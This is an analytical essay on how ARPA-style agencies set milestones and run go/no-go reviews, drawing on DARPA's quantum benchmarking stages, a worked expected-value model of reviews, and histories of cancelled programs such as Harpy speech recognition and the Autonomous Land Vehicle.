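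ARPA-H can also impose such requirements later, when it asks outside teams for proposals. For example, teams proposing work for PARADIGM, its program to bring hospital-quality care to rural areas, had to explain how they would take affordability and accessibility into account (ARPA-H, 2025).

The new guide connects the remaining answers more closely. Each technical part of a program must now address a limitation the applicant identified in current practice, and the exams must show that the program is overcoming those limitations. Under the 2023 guide, an applicant could more easily describe one problem and set a test for something else. The stricter version should help a reviewer interpret a missed target.

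### Objections and replies

Some important research is hard to measure, so its managers may struggle to answer the question about exams. Russell says that many problems suit this kind of agency because nobody can credibly tell at first whether a solution will work. RAND's *How Advanced Research Project Agencies Pick Their Programs* distinguishes work that pushes existing technology toward specific performance targets from work that searches for new knowledge. Exams are much easier to write for the first kind. A manager who needs approval might therefore choose a goal because it is measurable, even if another goal matters more.

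In the discussion collected by The Learning Agency, former DARPA program manager Christian Macedonia proposed getting around this by adding a question that lets managers claim an exemption from the whole list if they explain why. Others think the questions are already flexible enough. Steven Buchsbaum, another former manager, calls them a "useful conversation starter". Bob Douglass, who also managed DARPA programs, considers them a first filter, after which an agency can look at legal, ethical and other matters.

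But if the questions only start a conversation, a manager may not feel bound by the answers two years later. In his Issues in Science and Technology essay, Russell complains that people treat the questions as merely "suggestive", or use them after the fact to justify decisions they made by instinct. He wants agencies to apply them strictly when ending programs as well as when starting them, because governments tend to keep funding whatever they have begun. Russell has the better argument about ending programs. Macedonia's exemption could even help, since an agency that openly excused a few unusual programs would have less reason to be lenient with the rest.

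The questions may also favor people who are good at pitching. ARPA-H tells applicants that their objective should seem like a "no brainer" and their evidence should convince readers it is feasible. After some rounds of revision, successful applicants give a talk to the agency's staff. According to the Report on Research Compliance (2022), ARPA-H planned from the start to hire managers partly for their ability to pitch a program. An applicant who is frank about long odds could easily make a worse impression than one who ignores them.

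ARPA-H has some protection against this. Candidates must explain how the program might fail, and a technical specialist at the agency helps them refine their ideas before the talk, which should reduce the advantage of a practiced speaker. Independent measurement is probably the best protection, because a manager can't improve a test result by being persuasive. But it only helps once the program is running, after the agency has hired the manager and committed the money.

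Vincent Sabio, a former DARPA program manager, objects that managers have to state an objective but not the problem behind it, so a program could achieve its objective and leave the problem unsolved. ARPA-H fixed this by adding "What health problem are you trying to solve?" to the first question. Sanj Sivapiragasam, who has worked on DARPA projects, would rather ask about the desired outcome, because some research creates an ability that nobody had thought of as missing. John Garofolo, who managed a program at IARPA, later added a question about what would happen if nobody pursued the idea.

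These proposed additions are mostly about choosing a better program or avoiding harm from a successful one, and none would require a manager to say what result should end the program.

These former managers also don't offer data on whether programs with better answers do better. Russell suggests that agencies could find out by recording managers' predictions of success and examining afterward what went right and wrong. RAND also recommends that the agencies conduct such postmortems consistently. The answers to the Heilmeier questions would be a good place to start, since managers write them before they know how the research will turn out. Russell warns that secrecy and constant staff turnover would make the data hard to collect.

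## Milestones and go/no-go reviews

Once DARPA approves a program, the manager has to turn the exams promised in answer to the last Heilmeier question into milestones that performers can agree to meet. For each milestone, someone has to decide what to measure, what result is good enough, when to test, who runs the test, and what DARPA may do in response to the result.

### Turning a goal into a test

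A program manager can set milestones by working backward from the goal. Suppose a program aims for a battery that stores twice as much energy per kilogram as today's best and survives 1,000 charges. The new chemistry has to store that much energy, keep doing so after repeated charging, and be practical to make in a factory. Each of these conditions can become a phase. By month 12, teams might have to reach the energy target in a cell the size of a coin. By month 30, they might need a full-size cell that keeps 80% of its capacity after 1,000 charges. DARPA would pay for a trial production line only after teams had met both targets.

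In the first phase, the metric is energy per kilogram, the threshold is twice today's figure, and the test date is month 12. The coin-sized cell comes first because it is cheap and tests the most doubtful assumption. A team that began with the production line could spend most of the money before finding out that the chemistry doesn't work.

The threshold is harder to choose than the metric. Managers can base it on what the next phase needs. If the finished battery must double today's energy per kilogram and its casing will add a tenth to its weight, the cells themselves must more than double it. Managers can also start from the best existing result and require an improvement too large to be measurement error. Or they can ask the teams what they expect to achieve, but then a team may pass only because its forecast was cautious. Some programs set the final targets years ahead, as ARPA's speech-understanding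 program did in the 1970s when it asked for a vocabulary of 1,000 words.

The manager also has to specify the test conditions. Otherwise, a team could make 500 battery cells, submit the best one and pass without having a battery anyone could sell. Jackel used methods from experimental physics for the robot field tests he helped plan. His role put an expert in charge of the tests, but a manager who designed the program and helped choose the teams also wants them to do well.

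### A staged review of quantum computers

DARPA's Quantum Benchmarking Initiative (QBI) separates the two roles further. Companies are already spending heavily on quantum computers, which use the quantum states of atoms, light or circuits to do calculations that might be impractical on ordinary machines. DARPA wants to know whether anyone can build a useful one by 2033, meaning one whose computations are worth more than the computer costs.

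The initiative has three stages. The table is based on DARPA's *Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Topic (QBIT)* (2026), a call for new companies to enter the first stage.

| Step | Timing | What happens | Most DARPA will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage A: kickoff | Month 1 | The company meets the government's technical team and submits a report | $150,000 |
| Stage A: design review | Month 4 | The company presents a draft design for the whole computer | $500,000 |
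| Stage A: final report | Month 6 | The company revises the design after the government's comments | $350,000 |
| Stage B | About 12 months | The government team examines the company's research plan, its risks, and the prototypes that would reduce them | $15 million |
| Stage C | About 36 months, depending on the company's plan | The government team tests components and prototypes, and assesses the final design | $300 million |

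The early stages cost much less than the last one, so DARPA can look at many companies before it commits large sums to any of them.

The official exit criterion for each Stage A milestone is a "milestone report", with no numerical pass mark. A company that delivers its three reports can collect up to $1 million, but DARPA decides separately whether to invite it to negotiate a Stage B agreement.

DARPA has a good reason not to set a single numerical threshold. *Stage B Selection* (DARPA, 2025) explains that the companies use very different technologies, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. A required number of qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, would mean something different for trapped ions than for particles of light. But without a published threshold, outsiders can't check whether DARPA held every company to the same standard.

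The companies help define what counts as a useful computer. In its answers to applicants' questions, DARPA says it will generally measure computational value in dollars and expects applicants to describe how they would calculate it. A company that expects to finish in 2036 can still apply if it explains what it will have achieved by 2033 and how it might go faster. This flexibility makes sense for a six-month review of a design, but it would be more worrying in Stage C, where a generous estimate of the computer's value could let a company pass when it should fail.

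DARPA is also careful not to become a company's main funder. Of the $15 million available in Stage B, $5 million is for tasks common to all companies. The other $10 million pays for preparation for Stage C, and these payments can't exceed a third of the company's annual spending on developing the computer. In Stage C the limit is half of annual spending. A company that DARPA turns down loses the payments and the endorsement, but can continue its research with its investors' money.

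### Who does the measuring

Joe Altepeter, who founded the initiative and calls himself a quantum skeptic, assembled about 200 specialists to examine the companies' claims. According to Breaking Defense's *DARPA plans ‘major expansion’ of quantum computing push next month* (2025), the specialists come from government laboratories such as Los Alamos and government-funded research centers such as Johns Hopkins. They stay with their own employers but spend 60 to 70% of their time on DARPA's quantum work. The team roughly doubles in size and cost at each stage.

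Altepeter wanted experts with no financial stake in the outcome. DARPA may refuse to fund a company's quantum computer if that company is also being paid to help with the evaluation. The evaluators can question applicants before Stage A starts. Under the 2026 call, a company presents for an hour and then answers questions for two hours.

DARPA makes the decisions, with advice from the evaluators. That leaves one conflict of interest, because the initiative, which Altepeter expected to cost more than $1 billion, would have little to do if every company failed. He told Breaking Defense that he was trying to eliminate companies and worried that more good ones might qualify than he could afford. In March 2026, DARPA announced that Micah Stoutimore was taking over from him.

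### Who has passed so far

The first results came from a pilot program with four companies. A government team started working with Microsoft and PsiQuantum at the beginning of 2023, and by February 2025 both had reached the program's final stage. Altepeter had expected no company to get that far. Atom Computing and QC82 had dropped out in earlier reviews.

In April 2025, DARPA announced that it had chosen nearly 20 companies for Stage A of the expanded initiative (DARPA, 2025). A DARPA (2025) presentation names 16, and 11 of these had entered Stage B by 6 November. The other five were Alice & Bob, Atlantic Quantum, HPE, Oxford Ionics and Rigetti. Not all five should be counted as failures, because by then IonQ had bought Oxford Ionics and Google had bought Atlantic Quantum. DARPA also removes companies from its public list when they finish a stage, and doesn't list them again until they sign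 a contract for the next one.

On 7 October 2026, DARPA announced that Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ had moved from Stage B to Stage C, where they joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum. Seven companies are still in Stage B, and Google and the French company Quandela are in Stage A. Companies advance at different times, so the seven may still reach Stage C. DARPA now thinks it more likely than not that at least one company will build a useful quantum computer by 2033.

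Atom Computing failed a review in the pilot and then passed two. DARPA had told both unsuccessful companies that they could try again. DARPA has not published enough to tell whether Atom Computing improved its design, the evaluators were wrong the first time, or DARPA changed its standards. A permanent ban after the first failure would have removed a company that DARPA now considers worth up to $300 million.

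None of this shows yet that the reviews pick the right companies. Promotion to Stage C has depended mainly on designs and plans, although IonQ says it also gave DARPA data from prototypes. *DARPA picks 4 more teams to prove a useful quantum computer* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes Stoutimore as saying, "Stage C is where we begin moving from plans to proof." If all six companies fail to build a useful machine, DARPA will learn about the quality of its earlier reviews as well as about quantum computing.

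### What a review is worth

A review costs money and will sometimes stop a project that would have worked. Its value depends on how well it separates good projects from bad ones, as an invented example can show.

Suppose a project has a 20% chance of being viable, and nobody knows at the start whether it is. Phase one costs 10 and phase two costs 50. If the project is viable and goes through both phases, it pays 200. Otherwise it pays nothing. An agency that commits to both phases can expect

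0.2 × 200 − 60 = −20.

Now add a review after phase one that passes 80% of viable projects and 10% of non-viable ones. Out of 100 such projects, 20 are viable and 16 of those pass. Of the 80 that are not viable, 8 pass. The agency therefore pays for phase two in only 24 cases out of 100, and the expected value per project is

0.16 × 200 − 10 − 0.24 × 50 = +10.

The review turned a project that wasn't worth starting into one that is. A less accurate review can undo this:

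| Review | Viable projects that pass | Non-viable projects that pass | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | −20 |
| Accurate | 80% | 10% | +10 |
| Too easy on bad projects | 80% | 40% | −2 |
| Too hard on good projects | 50% | 10% | +1 |

There is a general formula behind the table. Each viable project that passes earns 200 − 50 = 150, and a fifth of projects are viable, so this contributes up to 30. Each non-viable project that passes wastes 50, and four fifths of projects are non-viable, so this costs up to 40. If *s* is the share of viable projects that pass and *f* is the share of non-viable ones that pass, then

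expected value = −10 + 30*s* − 40*f*.

If the review passes 80% of viable projects, it must pass fewer than 35% of the others for the agency to break even. The formula leaves out the cost of the test. In the last row of the table, a test that costs more than 1 would use up the whole gain.

We can learn little about how well a review works from the share of projects that pass. The accurate review passes 24% of all projects, but a lottery that passed the same share would leave the agency with an expected loss of 12.4. So the fact that 11 of 16 quantum companies got through Stage A isn't very informative. To judge that review, we would need to know how many of the 11 can build a useful computer and how many of the other five could have.

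The accurate review would save less if it came after most of the money had been spent. If phase one cost 40 and phase two cost 20, the total would be the same, but the expected value would fall from +10 to −12.8.

### Passing the wrong test

In the example, the review's value depends on how well passing its test predicts that the project will work. Altepeter illustrates this with a space-launch program that judges teams by the highest altitude they have reached. A person on a ladder would beat a team testing a rocket motor on the ground. Altitude is easy to measure and related to the goal, but here it rewards the wrong team.

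A contractor can meet a program's milestones without making much progress toward its goal. DARPA had this problem in the 1980s with the Autonomous Land Vehicle, an early self-driving vehicle meant for military scouting. *A Note on the Changing Faces of (D)ARPA* (Gilliam, 2025) describes how the main contractor, Martin Marietta, pressed the agency to define specific intermediate benchmarks, then found ways to meet them with as little new technology as possible. A vehicle could therefore pass its demonstrations without bringing DARPA much closer to one that could cross unfamiliar ground.

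University researchers on the project had the opposite problem. Many wanted to develop scientifically interesting computer vision algorithms, which often failed in a real vehicle. A benchmark for scientific interest would have been no better than the one Martin Marietta met.

Gilliam thinks new procurement rules made matters worse. Managers used to talk informally with researchers about what they expected before anyone signed a contract. After 1984, potential contractors were legally competitors, so managers had to be much more careful about such conversations. A contractor who doesn't know or care what the manager really wants will pay more attention to the written benchmark, so any flaw in it matters more.

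DARPA dropped Martin Marietta at the end of the first phase, and work toward the project's aims continued mainly in a group at Carnegie Mellon University that combined research with practical engineering. The phased contracts worked as intended by letting DARPA drop a contractor after about two years. But because the contractor was meeting its benchmarks, people at DARPA had to notice for themselves that it wasn't doing what they wanted.

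To make a test harder to pass without real technical progress, DARPA could run a vehicle on a route the contractor hasn't seen, or test it in different weather and lighting. It could also require the contractor to explain which part of the result came from new technology. Each of these measures makes the test more expensive and gives the contractor more to dispute afterward.

### After a missed target

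Martin Marietta lost its place even though it had met its benchmarks. More often, a performer misses a target and keeps its funding. The manager can use a threshold to judge a test result, but still has to decide how to respond.

The right decision depends on why the team missed the target. If a supplier delivered a part six months late, the manager can extend the deadline. If one of a team's three tasks is failing, the manager can cut it and pay for the other two. If the original target no longer makes sense, the manager can change the scope of the work, as ARPA-E often does. If the basic idea has failed, the manager can drop the team. If every team has failed for the same reason, DARPA can end the program. Gilliam quotes a history of DARPA computing in which a failing project had to be "invigorated, redirected, or abandoned".

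This discretion is useful because tests are imperfect, but it can also make the tests pointless. In the invented example, suppose the agency uses the accurate review but lets half of the projects that fail it continue anyway, without trying to pick the better ones. Then 90% of viable projects and 55% of non-viable ones continue, and the expected value drops from +10 to −5.

A good manager would save only some of the projects that fail, and would need strong evidence from outside the test before granting an exception. Only about 5% of the projects that fail the accurate review are viable, and phase two is worth paying for only if the chance of success is above 25%. A part that arrived late might justify an exception if the team can show that everything else worked. The team's confidence that it will pass next time is weak evidence, because almost every team will say that.

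A company could also meet every target and still lose its funding because Congress cut the budget. IonQ's Stage C agreement, for example, is worth up to $300 million and runs through 2029, but anything beyond the first payment depends on future appropriations and on DARPA's funding decisions.

### Tether and the computer scientists

After Tony Tether became director in 2001, programs often had to show results every 12 to 18 months to keep their funding. Before DARPA began paying for a program, he also often wanted a military service to promise that it would continue funding the work if the research met certain benchmarks. Gilliam calls this arrangement a budget wedge. The September 11 attacks and the wars that followed increased the pressure for technology that soldiers could use soon.

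The fall in university funding under Tether was steep in computer science. By DARPA's own figures, it dropped from $214 million in 2001 to $123 million in 2004, although the agency's total spending on the field rose slightly, from $546 million to $583 million.

In 2005, computer scientists complained to Congress that reviews after 12 or 18 months push researchers toward problems they already know how to solve. They argued that nobody can schedule a fundamental discovery. A professor also can't easily promise a doctoral student five years of work on money that might stop after one. The critics contrasted this with the 1960s, when DARPA gave large computing grants to a few university departments and let them spend part of the money on their own interests.

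Tether told the House Science Committee that DARPA had not abandoned computer science. He said its total spending on the field had held up, and more of the work was now in multidisciplinary programs. Some university funding had ended along with particular programs, including work connected with Total Information Awareness, a data-mining program that Congress had stopped. He also saw DARPA's job as turning discoveries into military capabilities rather than supporting a scientific field for its own sake.

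Tether was right that the reviews can't explain the whole decline. The computer scientists also blamed secrecy and restrictions on foreign researchers, which would have driven universities away even if the deadlines had been generous. But the complaint about deadlines could be valid even if the total budget was steady, because DARPA could spend the same amount on computer science while moving the money from questions that take ten years to questions that take one.

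The invented example helps to explain why this could be costly. Suppose success pays 2,000 instead of 200, as it might for research that starts a new industry. The accurate review now lowers the expected value from 340 to 298, because losing a fifth of the viable projects costs more than the agency saves by stopping the bad ones. If the deadline is so short that only half of the viable projects can pass, the expected value falls to 181. Strict early reviews make more sense for expensive projects with moderate payoffs than for cheap research with a small chance of an enormous one.

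Short deadlines did not prevent all ambitious work. Geoff Ling, a program manager under Tether, started Revolutionizing Prosthetics, which developed artificial arms that people could control through their nervous systems. Gilliam considers it one of DARPA's most ambitious programs. But a team can test an artificial arm in stages, showing first that it moves, then that a patient can control it, and then that the patient can pick up a cup. The arms also had an obvious use in wartime. A researcher looking for a new theory of computation may have nothing like this to demonstrate after a year, even if the idea is good.

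DARPA has loosened its requirements before. Its spending, adjusted for inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976, and computing researchers thought it spent too little on basic research under Heilmeier. His successor, Robert Fossum, wanted Robert Kahn to run the computing office, and Kahn agreed on the condition that DARPA spend more on basic research. Fossum accepted, and by 1982 the office's budget had recovered to $82 million.

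## Programs that were ended, and why

In 1976, while Heilmeier was director, DARPA let a five-year program on speech understanding finish without a successor. The program's best system had met its targets, according to its builders. The milestones were unusually clear, which makes the program a good first test of the common belief that DARPA programs end because they miss their milestones.

### Speech Understanding Research

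In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the director of ARPA's Information Processing Techniques Office, asked a group of experts for a computer system that could understand continuous speech. He wanted it within three years, and it had to handle 10,000 words from any number of speakers, in real time and against background noise. Bill Woods, who worked on the program at the company Bolt, Beranek and Newman, recalled their answer in Science Applications, Inc.'s *Minutes of the Speech Understanding Workshop* (1975). They said they couldn't do that, but had a good chance if Roberts gave them five years and "a reasonable set of objectives".

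The experts included Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, and J.C.R. Licklider, the psychologist who first ran Roberts's office. They cut the vocabulary to 1,000 words and limited the speakers, the subject and the noise. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), Roberts went ahead against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He committed $3 million a year for five years, mostly to groups at five organizations, and intended to follow this with another five-year project.

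Early experiments suggested that the limits were sensible. People who tried to read speech from spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, got about a quarter of the individual sounds wrong. When they could also search the vocabulary by computer and consider which words made sense together, they identified 96% of the words. A machine given information about what a speaker was likely to say might therefore make up for sounds it couldn't identify.

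The system that came closest to the targets was Harpy, from Carnegie Mellon University. Raj Reddy, in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, compares its performance with the 1971 goals:

| Target set in 1971 | Harpy in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Connected speech from many cooperative speakers | Five speakers, three men and two women |
| Quiet room and a good microphone | Computer terminal room and a close-talking microphone |
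| Slight tuning for each speaker | 20 to 30 sentences from each speaker |
| 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Artificial syntax and a highly constrained task | Requests for documents, with an average of 33 possible words at each point |
| Less than 10% semantic error | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | 28 million |

A system made a semantic error when it misunderstood a request. Harpy could get a small word wrong and still find the right documents, so its semantic error rate was lower than its sentence error rate. The program's steering committee reported 91% sentence accuracy for Harpy in *Speech understanding systems* (1977).

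Reddy's group had reached Harpy by building several systems that it meant to throw away. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, got 45% of words wrong over a range of tasks. Dragon, in 1974, was more accurate but five to ten times slower. It stored every permitted sentence as a path through a network of sounds, then searched all the paths for the one that best matched the recording. Harpy kept the network but dropped any path that fell well behind the best one, which saved a lot of computing. Both of the earlier systems, which Harpy came from, would have failed a 1974 review that required anything near the final accuracy.

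### Did Harpy pass?

Reddy calls the program one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true "on time and within budget". But some researchers, and some of DARPA's own managers, thought the program had failed. According to the National Research Council, they disagreed because nobody had worked out the full details of the testing when the program began.

The targets were open to interpretation. They required "many" speakers but gave no number, and Harpy was tested on five. They also allowed an artificial syntax, with no limit on how artificial it could be. Harpy had a vocabulary of 1,011 words, but on average only 33 were possible at any point in a sentence, and it could not handle a sentence outside its network. Carnegie Mellon's other main system, Hearsay-II, was designed to handle less predictable speech. Its semantic error rate was 16% with Harpy's simple grammar and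 26% with a harder one, so it missed the target. A system that SRI and the System Development Corporation developed together never went through the final tests.

Reddy had an interest in the outcome, but he has the better case on whether the program met its written targets. One success was enough, since ARPA had funded competing approaches to find one that worked. The doubters were right that meeting the targets didn't mean much for ordinary use. The 1971 targets didn't require Harpy to work over the telephone or without tuning itself to each speaker. In a separate test on spoken digits, its error rate rose from 2% to 7% when it had to handle 20 speakers without that tuning, and to as much as 11% over the telephone.

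### Heilmeier and the AI laboratories

ARPA had begun to press AI researchers for results before Heilmeier arrived. In *An Interview with Edward Feigenbaum* (1989), Feigenbaum, who ran an AI group at Stanford, recalls that around 1970 Lukasik wanted to know what AI had done for him lately. Feigenbaum helped prepare a long written answer. The most persuasive part was about Dendral, his group's program, which could work out the structure of molecules, a task that normally took a chemist with a doctorate.

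Licklider returned to run the computing office in January 1974. He found that Lukasik wouldn't accept a proposal without milestones, and thought Lukasik preferred proposals with more of them. Telepolis' *Creating the Needed Interface* quotes his recollection of a Stanford proposal that was full of good ideas but had to be completely restructured to include milestones. Les Earnest, who helped run Stanford's AI laboratory, objected that "there's no way to schedule discoveries".

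Heilmeier cared more about who would use the research. On 2 April 1975, Licklider warned the researchers in a message of a growing tendency at the top of ARPA "to devalue basic research". The agency had spent more than $50 million on AI over a decade, and it was natural for a new director to ask what national defense had gained. Most people, when asked, said they didn't know, or "nothing". Licklider's office credited AI research with programming techniques that were by then common and with much of time-sharing, which lets many people use one computer at once. Licklider thought defense officials were really asking where the intelligent weapons were.

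By then Heilmeier had instructed ARPA to stop funding AI as an open-ended field of research. The AI budget would stay level for the time being, but some of it had to pay for military applications, and Licklider was to ask other agencies to pay for more of the basic research. Some laboratories would get extensions of only about six months while they redirected their work. Heilmeier's list of useful projects included a computer that could read Morse code through interference and another that could pick out key words in speech. He had criticized the speech program because no military service was lined up to take over its results, but he was now willing to support speech understanding if the military had a clear use for it.

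In *Dr. George Heilmeier* (2007), his interview with DARPA, Heilmeier recalled that the AI researchers didn't send him interesting proposals or write reports he could use to judge their progress. He said they agreed that the laboratories would work on some near-term military problems and DARPA would continue to fund their basic research. Several university scientists worked on Morse code, including how to identify an operator from the way they tapped the key. Another group tried to automate the reading of sonar traces, which some Navy specialists could interpret by eye. Heilmeier said both efforts were reasonably successful. He also admitted that he didn't understand some of the AI research and had to bring in other people to evaluate it.

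Feigenbaum remembers these as rough years for anyone defending AI, but he doesn't remember any cuts to his own budget and thinks any that happened were small. Heilmeier later became a leading supporter of AI at Texas Instruments, and Licklider came to wish he had explained the subject to him more patiently. For Feigenbaum's group, at least, the dispute seems to have affected the arguments needed to get money more than the amount, though the speech researchers did worse.

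### Why there was no second speech program

Marvin Denicoff, who funded computer science at the Office of Naval Research, thought Heilmeier had wanted to get rid of AI altogether. In the account that Telepolis quotes, Heilmeier asked the Jasons, a group of academic scientists who advise the Pentagon, to examine the field. After a bitter fight, he settled for ending the speech program as his "one pound of flesh". Denicoff sided with the researchers, and Heilmeier's own account describes a compromise but doesn't mention this bargain.

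Better evidence comes from the November 1975 workshop where Woods spoke. Major Carlstrom, who represented ARPA's computing office, opened the meeting by saying that funding was very strained and that ARPA's program would end in another year. He expected the agency to find it hard to keep spending at the same level. Carnegie Mellon first demonstrated Harpy ten months later, so ARPA was already planning to spend less on speech before it had seen the final results.

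A spectacular success might still have changed the agency's plans, but nobody had promised that passing the test would bring more money. Roberts had intended to fund a second five years, but he left the agency in September 1973. Those deciding in 1976 had little money, a director who wanted a military customer, and a test result that experts disputed. The dispute made it easier to refuse further funding, but it was probably not the main reason for the refusal.

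IBM and other companies continued the research. James and Janet Baker, who had developed Dragon at Carnegie Mellon, went to IBM and wrote a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary that took about an hour to decode one sentence. A second DARPA program would have faced the same shortage of computing power, so DARPA may have lost less by stopping than one would expect from Harpy's scores. The Bakers later founded Dragon Systems, which in 1997 released dictation software that could recognize continuous speech with a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

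DARPA returned to large-scale speech research in 1984, and this time its managers and the researchers agreed in detail on how to run the tests. DARPA and the National Bureau of Standards held annual evaluations, which also attracted companies and universities that DARPA wasn't paying. Every group could see which methods worked best and quickly adopted them. The National Research Council adds that the common tests may also have narrowed the range of methods people tried.

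### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

The new speech work belonged to Strategic Computing, a group of programs that DARPA began in 1983. Robert Kahn, who ran the computing office, wanted to develop better computers and software and let people find uses for them. The agency's director, Robert Cooper, didn't think he could persuade Congress to fund that. The Good Science Project describes how Cooper built his pitch around three military systems, with target dates and benchmarks along the way. Kahn thought it was foolish to promise particular machines when the research was so uncertain, but he eventually gave in.

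Clinton Kelly, a program manager, helped define the three systems. One would advise fighter pilots, another would help fleet commanders plan battles, and the third was Martin Marietta's self-driving scout, the Autonomous Land Vehicle. The benchmarks now showed managers whether the work was on schedule and gave politicians something they could understand.

Cooper also wanted work on the three systems to start at about the same time as research on their components. Waiting several years would have been politically awkward, because he had sold the whole effort on its applications. The builders of the land vehicle therefore had to show that it could drive before researchers had developed the computer vision it needed to drive well.

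The vehicle was an eight-wheeled truck with a video camera, a laser scanner and a cabin full of computers. Its schedule called for it to follow a road first, then avoid obstacles and cross open country, at increasing speeds. At the first demonstration, in May 1985, it followed about one kilometer of empty road near Denver at roughly 3 kilometers per hour, slower than most people walk. By 1987 it could reach about 20 kilometers per hour on the road. That year, a team from Hughes used it to cross about 600 meters of rough ground, with slopes, ravines and large rocks, at around 3 kilometers per hour.

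These were real advances, and the vehicle did what its early demonstrations required. But *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the effort, has a section on the vehicle called "The Tyranny of the Demonstration". An engineer with a public demonstration in three months has good reason to tune the existing software to the test road. A new vision method might work on many more roads in three years, but installing it now could make the vehicle fail in front of visitors. The software found the road partly by the road's color in the camera image, so shadows and changing light could cause errors. Engineers could tune it for the road near Denver without solving that problem for other roads.

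The demonstrations also took up vehicle time that university groups needed to test their methods. Carnegie Mellon built its own vehicle, Navlab, and could then try out an idea without fitting it into Martin Marietta's schedule.

DARPA stopped the demonstrations and wound down the program in the late 1980s. The computing budget was tight, and Jack Schwartz, who took over the computing office in November 1987, was skeptical of much AI research. Despite its successful demonstrations, the vehicle was also far from what the Army would need for reconnaissance. That shortfall was closer to a technical failure than anything in Harpy's case, although the program didn't end because the vehicle failed a scheduled test. In 1995 a later Navlab steered itself for about 98% of a trip across the United States, mostly on highways. DARPA returned to off-road driving in 2004 with a desert race for driverless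 vehicles. None finished that year, but five completed a similar course in 2005.

Pilot's Associate, the system for fighter pilots, also passed its demonstrations. In March 1988 Lockheed's version dealt with a stuck fuel valve in a simulator, planned a new mission and advised the pilot on how to escape an attack. It took 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of computing, but its managers had expected this and were counting on faster computers by about 1990. The Air Force was so pleased that it asked for a version that could fly within three years. Another demonstration succeeded in November 1989. Despite these results and the Air Force's enthusiasm, it was clear by about 1991 that nobody would finish the system.

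### When the customer or Congress stops paying

SPEAKeasy, the software-based military radio, did better than expected in an exercise. Six months later it lost its last thirty months of funding because a new director had changed priorities, a decision that had almost nothing to do with the radio's performance.

The Navy, the intended customer for the Arsenal Ship, withdrew from the program before the ship was tested. DARPA and the Navy had begun the joint program in 1996 to develop a ship that would carry about 500 missiles with a crew of no more than 50. It would have few sensors of its own and would rely on other ships and aircraft to find its targets. The Navy set a limit on the price and left most of the design to competing teams of companies.

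Admiral Jeremy Boorda, the head of the Navy and the arsenal ship's main champion, died in May 1996. The ship also had to compete for money with the Navy's next destroyer. Congress provided much less for 1998 than the Navy had requested, and in October 1997 the Navy canceled the program, citing a lack of money. The companies were still working on designs, so there was no ship to test at sea. The Navy later converted four ballistic-missile submarines to carry up to 154 cruise missiles each, which gave it some of the same firepower.

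Total Information Awareness ended because critics feared that, if it succeeded, the government would use it to watch ordinary citizens. DARPA began the program after the September 11 attacks to develop software that could search government and commercial records for signs of terrorist planning. John Poindexter, a former national security adviser who had been at the center of the Iran-Contra scandal, ran the office in charge.

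In early 2003 Congress restricted the Total Information Awareness program and demanded a report on it. DARPA renamed the program Terrorism Information Awareness, which did little to satisfy critics, and Congress removed the funding for Poindexter's office that September. Some of the research continued under intelligence agencies. Better test results could not have saved the program, because technical tests can't settle whether the government should have a technology, and more accurate software would have made the critics' main worry, surveillance of Americans, worse.

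### A spaceplane, a nuclear rocket and a seaplane

DARPA set a clear test for the XS-1, a reusable spaceplane. It had to fly ten times in ten days and eventually launch small satellites for about $5 million per flight. The agency chose Boeing to build it in 2017. In 2018 Boeing's engine supplier, Aerojet Rocketdyne, fired the main engine ten times in ten days on a test stand, so one of the most doubtful parts of the plan seemed to work.

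In January 2020 Boeing withdrew from DARPA's Experimental Spaceplane program, saying after a review that it would put its money into other programs. The company was then in serious financial trouble over its grounded 737 MAX airliners. DARPA said the engineering work had found no technical obstacle to success, but this is hard to check because no complete vehicle flew. Three teams had worked on the first phase, but only Boeing was left by the time it quit. Keeping a second company would have cost much more, but it might have saved the program.

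DRACO was a plan to fly a nuclear rocket engine in space. A reactor would heat hydrogen and push it out of a nozzle, using propellant about twice as efficiently as a good chemical rocket. DARPA wanted spacecraft that could move quickly between the Earth and the Moon, and NASA joined in 2023 because such an engine might shorten trips to Mars. The two agencies chose Lockheed Martin to build the spacecraft and planned to fly it by 2027.

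By early 2025, problems with testing a reactor on the ground had put that date in doubt. In May the White House proposed ending NASA's share of the work. Soon afterward Rob McHenry, DARPA's deputy director, said the agency was stopping because launches had become much cheaper and new studies had made the engine look less worthwhile. A nuclear engine can save money by reducing the amount of propellant that has to be launched. That saving shrinks as launches get cheaper, because a spacecraft can carry more propellant at less expense.

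McHenry's reason is a good one, and DARPA could have prepared for it. The answer to the Heilmeier question about current practice would have included the price of a launch, so the manager could have named a launch price below which the engine was no longer worth developing. Without such a figure, outsiders can't tell how much cheaper launches contributed to the decision compared with the testing problems or NASA's budget.

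DARPA also ended Liberty Lifter in 2025. The program aimed to develop a seaplane that could carry about as much as a large military transport. The plane would fly close to the water, where the air beneath the wings provides extra lift, and shipbuilders' methods would make it cheaper to build. DARPA originally planned a full-size demonstration aircraft, but stopped after design work, simulations and tests in water tanks, which it said had shown that such an aircraft was feasible.

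Stopping at the design may have been a sensible way to save money, since building the aircraft would have cost far more. But it also made the program's test easier to pass, because simulations can show that a design is promising but not that a huge seaplane will take off safely in rough water. DARPA hadn't said at the start that a convincing design would be enough, so the program is partly a success and partly a cancellation.

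### Do missed milestones end programs?

DARPA and its partners did not cite a clear test failure as the reason for ending any of these eight programs. Harpy met its numerical targets on a reasonable reading, the land vehicle passed its early demonstrations, and SPEAKeasy did better than expected. The other five programs never reached their main test. DARPA ended four of the eight on its own, and the Navy, Congress, Boeing and NASA had a part in ending the other four.

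Technical problems still mattered in several cases. The land vehicle was a long way from being useful, and the nuclear engine was hard to test. People deciding whether to keep funding a program consider how far it still has to go, as well as whether it passed its last milestone. A tight budget can then end a program that would have survived in a better year. In such cases, it makes little sense to single out either the technology or the money as the real reason.

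These eight programs were also expensive, controversial or historically important. Small programs that missed a target and quietly stopped are much less likely to appear in the public record. Missed reviews do end funding for individual teams, as Atom Computing and QC82 found in the quantum computing pilot. The common belief that missed reviews end funding is probably more accurate for teams than for whole programs, where the director also has to consider customers, Congress and other uses for the money.

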